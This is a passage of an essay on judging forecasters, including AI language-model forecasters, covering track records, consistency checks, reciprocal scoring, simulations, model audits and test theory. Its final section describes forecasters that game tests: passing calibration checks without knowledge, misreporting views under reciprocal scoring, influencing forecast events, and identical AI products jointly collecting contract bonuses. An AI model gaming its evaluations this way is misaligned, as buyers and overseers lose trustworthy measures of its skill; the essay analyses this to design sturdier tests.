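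The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast probably beat the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

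People's accuracy on short-run questions didn't predict which side they took in the long-run dispute. Its correlations with their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The short-range results didn't help a buyer choose between the two sides. Short-run and long-run skill could still be related, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. The test could also have missed a weak relationship. If half the variation in people's accuracy scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14, which is within the margin of error of about 0.15 for 169 people.

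The forecasters also erred in different directions, underestimating progress in AI and overestimating it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A client who noticed only the errors on AI and corrected every technology forecast upward would have made the climate forecasts worse.

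### AI progress

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts about AI with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Todd, one of the forecasters, predicted in August 2025 that the best AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more than most people expected, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

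Forecasters did worst on mathematical research. The Millennium Prize problems are famous open questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In December 2024, the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. In summer 2026, Alexander reports, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year. In September, OpenAI published a solution, with a computer-checked proof, to the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow.

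That last forecast looked only a few months ahead, well within the range where these forecasters had good records. They failed because the subject was changing in a way that past frequencies didn't capture.

Some forecasts about AI were accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a math benchmark, was a score of 40% at the end of that year, which was almost exactly right. The survey's forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 too low on simple computer tasks.

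### Were the forecasters just unlucky?

Alexander mentions that some experts see no problem. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty events a 5% chance, one should happen on average, and people will remember that one.

The reply is harder to defend when there are several surprises. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. If these forecasts were well calibrated and the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000. The results were not independent, since faster progress makes all four more likely. But however strongly they were linked, the chance of all four couldn't be higher than 2.3%, the lowest of the individual probabilities.

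The 5% forecast came a year after the Olympiad result, so the people who made it had time to learn from the earlier errors. For calibrated forecasters, the chance of being surprised both times is at most 0.023 × 0.05, or about 1 in 870. This figure overstates the case against the forecasters, because critics picked these cases after seeing the outcomes. Even so, bad luck seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, particularly since Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

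The pattern is weaker evidence that company leaders are good forecasters. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, and that he often set his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends. When the faster trend continued, everyone who had bet on it did well on dozens of questions at once. Some of them may just have had the right bias for that period. A few more years in which AI sometimes speeds up and sometimes slows down would be a better test.

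### Rare catastrophes

Sempere describes a world with a 2% risk of a pandemic or other large catastrophe. If that risk is per year, the catastrophe takes 50 years on average to occur. One forecaster correctly says 2% every year, and another says 0%. In each year without a catastrophe, the first scores 0.0004 and the second scores a perfect 0. The probability that the worse forecaster is still ahead is 82% after 10 years, 60% after 25 years and 36% after 50 years.

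In the year the catastrophe happens, the forecaster who said 0% gets a Brier score of 1 and the one who said 2% gets 0.9604 (lower is better), which cancels the lead the first had built up over 99 quiet years. Under the logarithmic score, the 0% forecast receives an infinite penalty. Both rules eventually rank the forecasters correctly, but only after the people who relied on the wrong one have suffered the catastrophe.

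More questions help if the risks are unrelated. If a hundred unrelated events each have a 2% chance of happening in a year, at least one will happen in 87% of years, so a forecaster who always says 0% will soon be caught. An insurer can test forecasts of factory fires this way. Nobody can do the same for a nuclear war or a pandemic that affects the whole world, because there is only one world to observe.

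In 1997, specialists on the spread of nuclear weapons put the chance of one being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No nuclear war came, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had come in those ten years, the specialists would have had a worse average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts, 0.85 compared with 0.73. The absence of nuclear war doesn't show which group was closer to the true risk. Even if that risk was 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would be more than a quarter.

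The two groups also gave nearly the same estimates for the longest periods, about 30% over 50 years and 40% over 100. Someone who trusted the specialists because of their better scores would therefore have learned almost nothing new about the risk through 2097.

Some questions resolve too late for the score to matter. For example, nobody would be alive to collect a prize for predicting human extinction. Sempere notes a similar problem with good outcomes: a forecaster who wants the prize should lean toward "no" when asked whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, because the prize will be worth little if the answer is "yes".

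### Questions about what a policy would do

Governments usually want to know what will happen if they choose one policy rather than another. A forecaster can estimate how likely crime is to rise if a law passes and how likely it is to rise if the law fails. Only one of these conditions can come true, so no one can score the other forecast. Prediction markets handle this by refunding the bets tied to the condition that didn't occur.

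Suppose a registry asks 300 questions of the form "if this bill passes, will this follow?", and 10% of the bills pass. It can score only 30 forecasts, and these may not be typical, since bills that pass tend to be more popular or less drastic. A forecast can also affect whether it gets scored. If a legislature rejects a bill because a forecaster warned it would be disastrous, nobody finds out whether the warning was right. Sempere describes the same difficulty with forecasting the chance of a disaster if nobody takes precautions, because a high forecast gives people a reason to take them.

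Even a perfect record on the conditional questions that resolve wouldn't show that a forecaster understands causes. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad, the opposition wins 80% of elections in bad times and 20% in good times, and the result has no effect on the economy. A calibrated forecaster should give an 80% chance of a bad economy if the opposition wins and a 20% chance if it loses. A voter who took that 60-point gap as the effect of electing the opposition would be wrong.

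Alexander describes how adding the other causes to the question partly solves this problem. In this example, a forecaster that gave separate answers for good and bad times would find no difference between the parties. Ten causes with two values each would create 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human to forecast, but an AI could forecast them all at a somewhat higher cost. The method works only if the forecaster includes every important cause, and an outsider can't confirm that from its scores.

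The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to measure causal forecasting in *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, play it again and observe both outcomes. The results could show how much accuracy a system loses when it moves from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones, though success in a game wouldn't prove success in politics. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them around late 2025. A year later, experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

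### When a record carries over

An outsider has good reason to rely on a record when the new question has the same topic and a similar horizon and kind. A system with 500 scored forecasts of interest rates three months ahead has earned some trust about interest rates next spring. That record gives much less reason to trust its forecasts about a border war or about interest rates in 2040.

Accuracy depends on the kind of question, even within one topic. Muehlhauser observes that Tetlock's early studies used carefully worded questions with fixed answers, while Open Philanthropy staff wrote their own forecasts quickly and often imprecisely. Good results on the first kind don't guarantee good results on the second. A forecaster who accurately predicts which party will win an election may also be poor at predicting the effects of the winner's policies.

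For a somewhat longer horizon, the buyer needs to know how fast the forecaster's accuracy declines. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a forum discussion of Muehlhauser's review, includes his reading of an unpublished chart from the Good Judgment Project. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, but superforecasters did much better and were roughly as accurate as they were at 125 days. This is encouraging for horizons of about a year, but a former prediction-market trader in the discussion points out that how accuracy changes with the horizon depends on the questions. Accuracy would stay high at every horizon for whether the sun will still exist, and low at every horizon for coin tosses.

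The wording of questions can also make accuracy decline over longer horizons, even if the forecaster is equally skilled at every range. Suppose an earthquake has a 0.1% chance of striking on any day, and the question is whether one will strike by December 31. On January 1 the right forecast is 31%. If none has struck by the start of December, it is 3%. The forecaster's expected score improves as the deadline approaches, although it knows no more about any particular day. A fairer test would ask about the same month at different times, such as asking in January and again in November whether an earthquake will strike in December.

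The tester should then compare the forecaster with a baseline at each distance, as in the study of nuclear weapons and borders. Collecting the results takes time. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed 111 questions about AI, with horizons from six months to more than six years, from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023 only 69 had clearly resolved, and early resolutions can distort the results for the rest.

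Suppose an AI system removes 35% of the baseline's error three months ahead, 30% at six months and 20% at a year. A buyer could reasonably expect it to retain some skill at 18 months, if the topic stays the same and nothing unusual happens. The buyer would have to extend that curve to 14 times its measured length for the question about colds in 2040, but a straight line through the last two points would reach zero skill at two years.

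## Checks that do not wait for the outcome

Researchers and regulators have developed several ways to judge long-range forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

### Consistency checks

A consistency check puts several logically related questions to a forecaster and tests whether the answers obey the laws of probability. The tester doesn't need to know the outcome or anything about the subject. Take a forecaster that puts the chance of an interest-rate rise next year at 30%, and the chance of a recession at 50% if rates rise and 20% if they don't. These numbers determine several others:

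- Negation: the chance that rates don't rise must be 70%.
- Conditional: the chance of both a rise and a recession must be 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%.
- Expected evidence: the overall chance of a recession must be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 29%.

If the forecaster gives a 40% chance of a recession when someone asks only about that, but its answers to related questions imply a different probability, at least one of its numbers is wrong, though the check can't show which.

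A checker can measure the size of a contradiction between forecasts by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, and will trade at those odds. A trader can sell the forecaster two contracts for 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the Democrats win and one that pays a dollar if the Republicans win. The trader collects $1.20, pays out at most $1, and keeps at least 20 cents whoever wins, a guaranteed profit called arbitrage.

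Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues applied this idea to ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They calculated the profit with a logarithmic rule, under which the 60/60 forecaster scores 0.041. A forecaster that gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% scores 0.010, which they chose as the threshold for failing. A forecaster that gives 89% and 1% also has a total ten points away from 100%, but it scores 0.057 because the odds change by a much larger factor between 1% and 11% than between 50% and 60%.

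They tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked each related question separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs based on questions from forecasting sites. The table shows how closely the models' arbitrage scores tracked their Brier scores. A correlation near 1 means the models with the worst contradictions were also the least accurate.

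| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Part of the correlation exists because models that forecast better tend to be better at other tasks too. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the combined arbitrage score. A second measure of inconsistency, based on random sampling, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

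Some checks are also too easy to pass. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten, including negation and expected evidence. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The three checks it fails are the ones whose arbitrage scores best tracked accuracy on the news questions.

Newer models still contradict themselves. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, about next-day stock returns. Each model answered 14 related questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. By betting against a model's contradictory answers, someone could guarantee a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar bet against the most consistent model and 20 cents against the least. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models in a similar order, with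 a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would distort the accuracy ranking.

The most consistent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, long before several of the others. Its contradictions increased when the query mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning. They almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one query. A tester should therefore ask the questions in separate sessions, as different customers would.

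Consistency checks work equally well at any horizon. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about single days two, five and ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit from betting against its inconsistent forecasts was 0.7 to 0.8 cents each time. This similarity doesn't show that the model forecasts as accurately ten years ahead as two.

A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. Suppose one puts the chance of a rate rise at 3%, and the chance of a recession at 5% if rates rise and 2% if they don't. If it puts the overall chance of a recession at 2.09%, it is just as consistent as a forecaster that gives 29% and whose other estimates imply 29%. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme case of a forecaster that assigns a 100% probability to every stock rising by exactly 150%.

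### Does forcing consistency improve accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to remove the arbitrage. The answers became more consistent on the checks the program targeted, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a correction can make a forecast less accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, and the smallest correction is to make both 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it wrong.

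Yuan and colleagues tried several corrections on a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web. Making the smallest changes that removed every contradiction improved its Brier score by 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the answers also removed every contradiction but made the score 4.0% worse. They got the best score by training a small model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together. This improved the score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and removed most of the contradictions.

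However, the small model's accuracy improved just as much (9.7%) when Yuan and colleagues trained it without any reward for consistency. When they hid the reasoning from it, the improvement fell to 2.7%, so the extra accuracy seems to have come mainly from the reasoning. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a related finding that training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts made it more consistent, even without training for consistency. Making a model more accurate may also make it more consistent, but the reverse is much less reliable.

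### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring replaces the outcome with the forecast of another skilled group. Organizers divide good forecasters into two teams, and each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, their best strategy is to look for the truth themselves.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested whether this works on questions that do resolve. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people ten questions about June 30, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. The prizes went to those closest to the actual outcomes in one group, to those closest to a superforecaster panel's forecasts in another, and to people drawn by lottery in the third.

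| Group | Median error, main measure | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on the panel's forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Lower scores are better, and zero is the lottery group's average, which a few very bad forecasters pulled up. On the main measure, people who predicted the panel did about as well as people who predicted the outcomes. On the second measure, which also covered estimates of how high or low each figure might go, those who predicted the panel did slightly but significantly worse (p = 0.03). Both groups clearly beat the people who had no reason to be accurate.

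The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder, but not that it produces accurate forecasts of distant events. The superforecasters were good at short-term questions like these, and the participants had reason to expect that, but nobody has comparable evidence about a panel's forecasts for 2100.

Karger and colleagues then used the method on questions that can never resolve. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 under 11 policies and two combinations of them. They had to assume that each policy took effect immediately with everything else unchanged, so that a policy wouldn't look harmful just because governments tend to adopt it when deaths are rising. The teams' forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting recommendations still look sound in hindsight. But the convergence is weak evidence, because the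 scoring rewarded forecasters for agreeing.

Forecasters can also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who win only if they all give the same answer. They could agree on 500 million after careful modeling, on 100 million after a quick search, or on zero after no work. Including one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent can rule out the low-effort answers, but this doesn't help if the diligent forecasters share a mistake.

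Reciprocal scoring can reward a forecaster for misreporting its own view. The superforecasters' forecast for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2.3%. A forecaster who thought the chance was 20%, but knew what the panel would say, would have earned the best reciprocal score by answering 2.3%.

A superhuman forecaster would constantly lose points for being right when the human panel was wrong. Replacing the panel with a second AI system wouldn't necessarily help. If both systems used the same underlying model, they could predict each other almost perfectly and share every error.

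Similar methods may still help find good forecasters quickly. The original Good Judgment Project needed nine months of outcomes to identify its best forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* suggests comparing forecasters with one another to identify promising people before their questions resolve.

### Early indicators

A forecast for 2040 usually implies something about 2030. If two forecasters disagree about a distant event, they can look for a nearer one they also disagree about. Here are two invented forecasts about whether the rate of colds will halve by 2040, with the start of a large vaccine trial as the nearer event.

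| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| A large trial begins by the end of 2030 | 20% | 80% |
| Colds halve by 2040 if it does | 23% | 48% |
| Colds halve by 2040 if it doesn't | 3% | 8% |
| Colds halve by 2040, overall | 7% | 40% |

The last row follows from the other three by the expected-evidence rule. If no trial has begun by the end of 2030, the evidence favors A by 4 to 1, because A gave that result an 80% chance and B gave it 20%. Their earlier forecasts imply that A should then say 3% and B 8%, so their disagreement would shrink from 33 percentage points to 5, ten years before the outcome.

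If a trial begins, the evidence favors B by 4 to 1, but A should now say 23% and B 48%. They still disagree about whether a vaccine in trials would lead to half as many colds, and the start of a trial gives no evidence about who is right. A second indicator could be whether the vaccine prevents most infections in the trial.

Both forecasters have to publish all these numbers in advance. Otherwise B could respond to the missing trial by saying that air cleaners had always been the more likely route. A good set of indicators covers each plausible route, so an indicator for air cleaners would be useful too.

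*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) calls good proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive" and proposes testing how well forecasters predict other forecasters' views on which questions are most informative. This would help organizers choose questions, but like reciprocal scoring, it could mislead them if everyone favored the wrong ones.

Small errors also compound when a forecast depends on a long chain of events. If each of five steps has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is 17%. A forecaster who gives each step 80% gets 33%, nearly twice as much. By the earlier formula, telling the 70% forecaster from the 80% one would take about 660 independent questions, so a few indicators would probably not reveal the error.

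### Simulated worlds

Researchers can rerun a simulation from the same starting point to observe how often an event happens, instead of whether it happened once. The first version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (June 2026) used the game Freeciv for this. Forecasters read a report on the state of a game and predict what will happen next. They also answer questions about the report itself, which helps researchers tell a bad forecast from a misread report.

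The November version, also called *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), uses eight Freeciv games, 15 cities in an open-source edition of SimCity, and four scenarios in a disease simulator. Researchers run each one many times with different random numbers. If an event happens in 600 of 1,000 runs, its true probability is about 60%.

This removes most of the luck from scoring. In the earlier example, it took about 750 real questions to show that a forecaster who says 60% is better than one who says 50%. In a simulation, 1,000 runs measure the true probability to within about three points, enough to show which forecaster was closer on a single question. Researchers would still need many different questions to show that the same forecaster is usually closer.

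Repeated runs also make forecasts of rare disasters testable. An event with a 2% chance will happen about 200 times in 10,000 runs, enough to expose a forecaster that always predicts 0% and would look accurate during a long quiet period.

Repeated runs can also measure the effect of a policy without a government having to try it. If a city goes bankrupt in 50% of the runs without a tax cut and 62% of the runs with one, the tax cut raised the risk by 12 percentage points. A forecaster who predicted that increase understood the effect in that city.

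The main weakness is that a simulator contains only the kinds of events that its programmers included. The code is also public, so an AI system could learn the rules or run the simulator itself. Eight games are a small sample of possible worlds, even if each supplies many questions.

Alexander suggests that the drop in accuracy from ordinary questions to causal ones may be similar in Freeciv and in the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast. That is a reasonable hope, but to confirm it, researchers would need real causal questions with known answers, such as those from randomized policy trials.

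### Auditing the method

Florida has had to trust forecasts of rare disasters since the 1990s. Insurers there need to know how much hurricanes will cost them in an average year and in a very bad one, but severe hurricanes are too rare for anyone to score such estimates properly. Insurers therefore use computer models that generate thousands of imaginary storms and calculate the damage. In 1995 the state created a commission of experts to decide which models are good enough.

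The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) describes how a model wins acceptance:

1. The company submits documents showing how the model meets six groups of standards, which cover general matters, meteorology, statistics, damage to buildings, insurance calculations and software.
2. The commission lists anything missing or unclear, and the company has a fixed time to correct it.
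3. A team of outside specialists visits the company and examines the model.
4. The company explains its trade secrets to the commission in a closed meeting.
5. The commission votes in public on each group of standards, with every member's vote on record.

Some of the standards resemble the other checks in this section. One requires the model to reproduce the losses from known hurricanes, and another concerns logical relationships, such as insured losses falling as deductibles rise. The commission revises its standards every two years and approves each version of a model separately.

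An insurance regulator with no training in meteorology can then rely on the commission's decision. State law requires insurers to justify their rates using methods the commission has accepted, and forbids them to adjust those methods. The regulator trusts that the specialists are competent and independent, that they saw everything important, and that the standards cover the ways a model could go wrong.

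That trust also depends on who sits on the commission. In November 2025, five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer systems. That left seven members, the minimum needed for a vote. The team of outside specialists still had three meteorologists and two statisticians, but no meteorologist would have voted on a model's meteorology.

The commission concludes that an accepted model produces "accurate and reliable" estimates, given current data and science. This is a judgment about how the model works, since there are too few severe hurricanes to check the results directly. The commission accepted models from six organizations under the 2023 standards. If two of those models give different average losses for the same house, at least one is wrong, and the commission's approval doesn't show which.

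An AI forecaster would be harder to audit than a hurricane model, which has separate parts for the frequency of storms, their winds and the damage they cause, each of which specialists can compare with measurements. A language model has no such parts, and its written explanation may leave out what determined its answer. An auditor could still check its sources, software and arithmetic. For an important question, the buyer could also ask the system to build an explicit model, such as a spreadsheet of the steps from vaccine trials to fewer colds, and have specialists audit that.

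### Which checks are worth most?

The ranking depends on whether a buyer wants to reject bad forecasters or find a good one. In the table, 1 is best.

| Check | Ruling out | What a failure shows | Confirming | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1 | At least one probability is wrong | 5 | The answers fit together |
| Method audit | 2 | The method has a specific flaw | 3 | Specialists found no serious flaw |
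| Early indicators | 3 | The forecaster was probably wrong about the first steps | 1 | It was probably right about the first steps |
| Simulated worlds | 4 | It forecasts poorly in that simulator | 2 | It can handle rare or causal questions when the rules are fixed |
| Reciprocal scoring | 5 | It disagrees with the panel | 4 | It can predict what skilled forecasters think |

Early indicators rank first for confirming a forecaster because they are the only check that tests new forecasts against real events. They rank lower for ruling one out because a single miss may be bad luck, while luck can't explain a contradiction between forecasts. Reciprocal scoring ranks last for ruling out a forecaster because one that disagrees with the panel may be more accurate than the panel.

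## Forecasters that set out to pass the test

A forecaster that knows how people will judge it can try to pass the test instead of trying to forecast accurately. It may try to pass without knowing anything about the subject, or it may have real expertise and use its good record to mislead people later. A forecaster with enough influence can also improve its score by changing the events it forecasts.

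### Calibration without knowledge

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved that forecasters whose probabilities are logically consistent should expect to be well calibrated in the long run. A forecaster who knows the true chance of rain each day will therefore pass a calibration test. A useful test also has to fail forecasters who know nothing, and calibration tests don't, because *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can become well calibrated whatever the weather does. Hart recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true".

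A hostile rainmaker who can work out each forecast in advance can make any forecaster fail the test. The rainmaker makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise, so every forecast is at least 50 points off. To prevent this, the forecaster has to choose partly at random, which keeps the rainmaker from knowing the day's forecast beforehand.

A simple method called forecast hedging does this. The forecaster uses only the numbers 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and tracks how often it rains on the days given each number. Suppose it has rained too often on the 40% days and too rarely on the 50% days. The forecaster then draws lots between 40% and 50%. Rain will make its record worse if it draws 40% and better if it draws 50%, and a dry day will do the opposite. The rainmaker must choose the weather without knowing the draw. The forecaster weights the draw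 so that the expected harm and benefit almost cancel whether it rains or not. The forecaster can always find a suitable number or pair of neighboring numbers, because it can't rain too rarely on 0% days or too often on 100% days.

Hart proves the result by treating forecasting as a game. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any dice the rainmaker rolled, it could announce the true chance of rain each day. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player in a finite game who has a good reply to every random strategy also has a single random strategy that works against all of them. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know the rainmaker's strategy. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the average calibration gap down to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for a gap of ten percentage points and 8,000 for a gap of five.

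This guarantee requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, so it doesn't cover the 500 questions that ForecastBench publishes at once. But an ignorant forecaster can often come close to passing the test by stating a base rate. In Metaculus's spring bot tournament, a constant forecast of 30% would have been about three percentage points off.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score, because no method can guarantee a good score. If a fair coin decides the weather, for example, nobody can expect to score better than 0.25. They also show that a client can fix a forecaster's calibration without knowing anything about the weather. The client takes the earlier days that had the same forecast and replaces the forecast with the share of those days on which it rained. If it has rained on 40% of days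 with a 70% forecast, the client reads the next 70% as 40%. In the long run, this removes the calibration error from the Brier score, so the client has little reason to pay extra for calibration.

### Harder tests for a single forecaster

A tester could look for patterns that an ignorant forecaster would miss. Suppose the weather repeats the sequence dry, dry, wet, wet. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated over all days, over odd days and over even days, but it always rains after two dry days, so the tester could separately check the days that follow two dry days. However, the survey *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a method by which an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass every check on a list, even an infinitely long one.

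In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) proved a much more general result. If a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass it at least 95% of the time, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever happens. The proof uses the same kind of game. For each way nature might behave, some forecaster would pass, so one random strategy passes against them all. Choosing the test secretly from a known set doesn't help, because the forecaster can prepare for the whole set.

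A proper score doesn't solve this problem if the tester has only one forecaster. To set a pass mark, the tester would have to know how well the best possible forecaster would score on those questions. Foster and Vohra therefore consider proper scores good for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one alone.

Sandroni's result shows that a strategy exists, but it may be too hard to carry out. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving very hard computational problems. In the version the survey describes, the outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. The tester can check the factors by multiplying them, but the forecaster has to find them, which is much harder.

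Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, found a test that no ignorant expert can be sure of passing. The expert has to submit a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for each day after every possible history. The tester rejects the theory if the outcomes follow any of certain sequences that are extremely unlikely under that theory. Whatever random method an ignorant expert uses to pick a theory, there are some sequences on which the expert will almost certainly fail.

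The test is very hard to use in practice because it requires a complete theory. For 20 days of rain or no rain, such a theory contains 1,048,575 probabilities, and for 100 days it contains about 10³⁰. An ordinary track record has only the 20 or 100 forecasts that the expert made. Instead of writing out a theory, a company might be able to hand over a frozen AI system, which the tester could run on invented histories. But Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail the test, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. Foster and Vohra add that a test of this kind can take an extremely long time to fail an ignorant forecaster.

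Testers can do better by ruling out some theories beforehand. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test in which the expert must name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a precise prediction about future frequencies. An uninformed expert can't reliably pass this test, but the test works only for processes that an expert can learn from data.

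### Testing forecasters against each other

A second forecaster makes the tester's job much easier. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, showed that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed within a fixed time. Like the skeptic's bets against forecaster B, the test compares the probabilities the two experts gave to the outcomes that occurred. If the uninformed expert is not detected, its forecasts must have been close to the informed expert's, so the buyer loses little by following the wrong one.

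*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends the calibration test instead. Its cross-calibration test groups periods by the forecasts of both experts. For example, one group might be all the months in which one expert gave a 40% chance of higher unemployment and the other gave 30%. If unemployment rose in 41% of those months, the second expert was wrong about them, even if its 30% forecasts were calibrated overall. An expert who knows the true probabilities always passes in the long run. If such an expert is also being tested, a false expert fails for all but a "small" set of possible true processes. "Small" is a technical term here and doesn't give the probability of catching a false expert.

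The test needs a lot of data. If each forecaster chooses among ten probability ranges, there are 100 possible groups for two forecasters and 1,000 for three. With two forecasters, a tournament of 300 questions would average only three questions per group.

Comparison also fails if the forecaster knows too much about its rival. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster who knows both the rival's method and the scoring rule knows the whole test, so the earlier results apply. A forecaster who only sees each of the rival's forecasts before submitting its own can use Foster and Hart's method to correct the rival's calibration. If the rival has a Brier score of 0.16, of which 0.01 is calibration error, an ignorant forecaster can get close to 0.15 in the long run and look like the better expert. Organizers can prevent this by hiding the rival's forecasts until the deadline, as Metaculus does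 with its professionals' forecasts.

The winner of a comparison may also be a bad forecaster. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 10%. A comparison should favor the first, whose expected Brier score is 0.26, compared with 0.41 for the second (lower is better). But someone who said 50% every day would do better than both, with an expected score of 0.25.

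Good calibration should be a minimum requirement for a forecaster, but it proves little by itself. It is much harder to fake a better proper score than strong, well-calibrated rivals get on the same questions, provided the forecaster couldn't see the answers.

### Contracts that only an expert would accept

A buyer could also try to identify informed forecasters by seeing who accepts a contract, but this fails if ignorant forecasters can pass the buyer's test just as often. Suppose the buyer pays $1,000 for a set of forecasts and charges a $10,000 penalty if the forecasts fail the test. If both kinds of forecaster can pass 95% of the time, both expect to gain $500, so both accept.

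*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) solves this problem with two forecasters. Each receives a payment proportional to the difference between their Brier scores, plus a small bonus. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of an event is either 20% or 60%, and the contract pays $10,000 times the difference, plus $200. A forecaster that knows the true chance can't expect to lose to its rival, so it expects at least $200. An ignorant forecaster's safest answer is 40%. If its rival knows the truth, it expects to lose $400 on the difference, or $200 after the bonus, so it refuses the contract if it wants to avoid the worst case. The contract works with a single question, and the buyer pays only the two bonuses, because one forecaster's gain on the difference is the other's loss.

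An ignorant forecaster that is less cautious might still accept, hoping that its rival is ignorant too. Two forecasters that always give the same answer would also each collect $200 without knowing anything. This could easily happen with two AI products that run on the same model.

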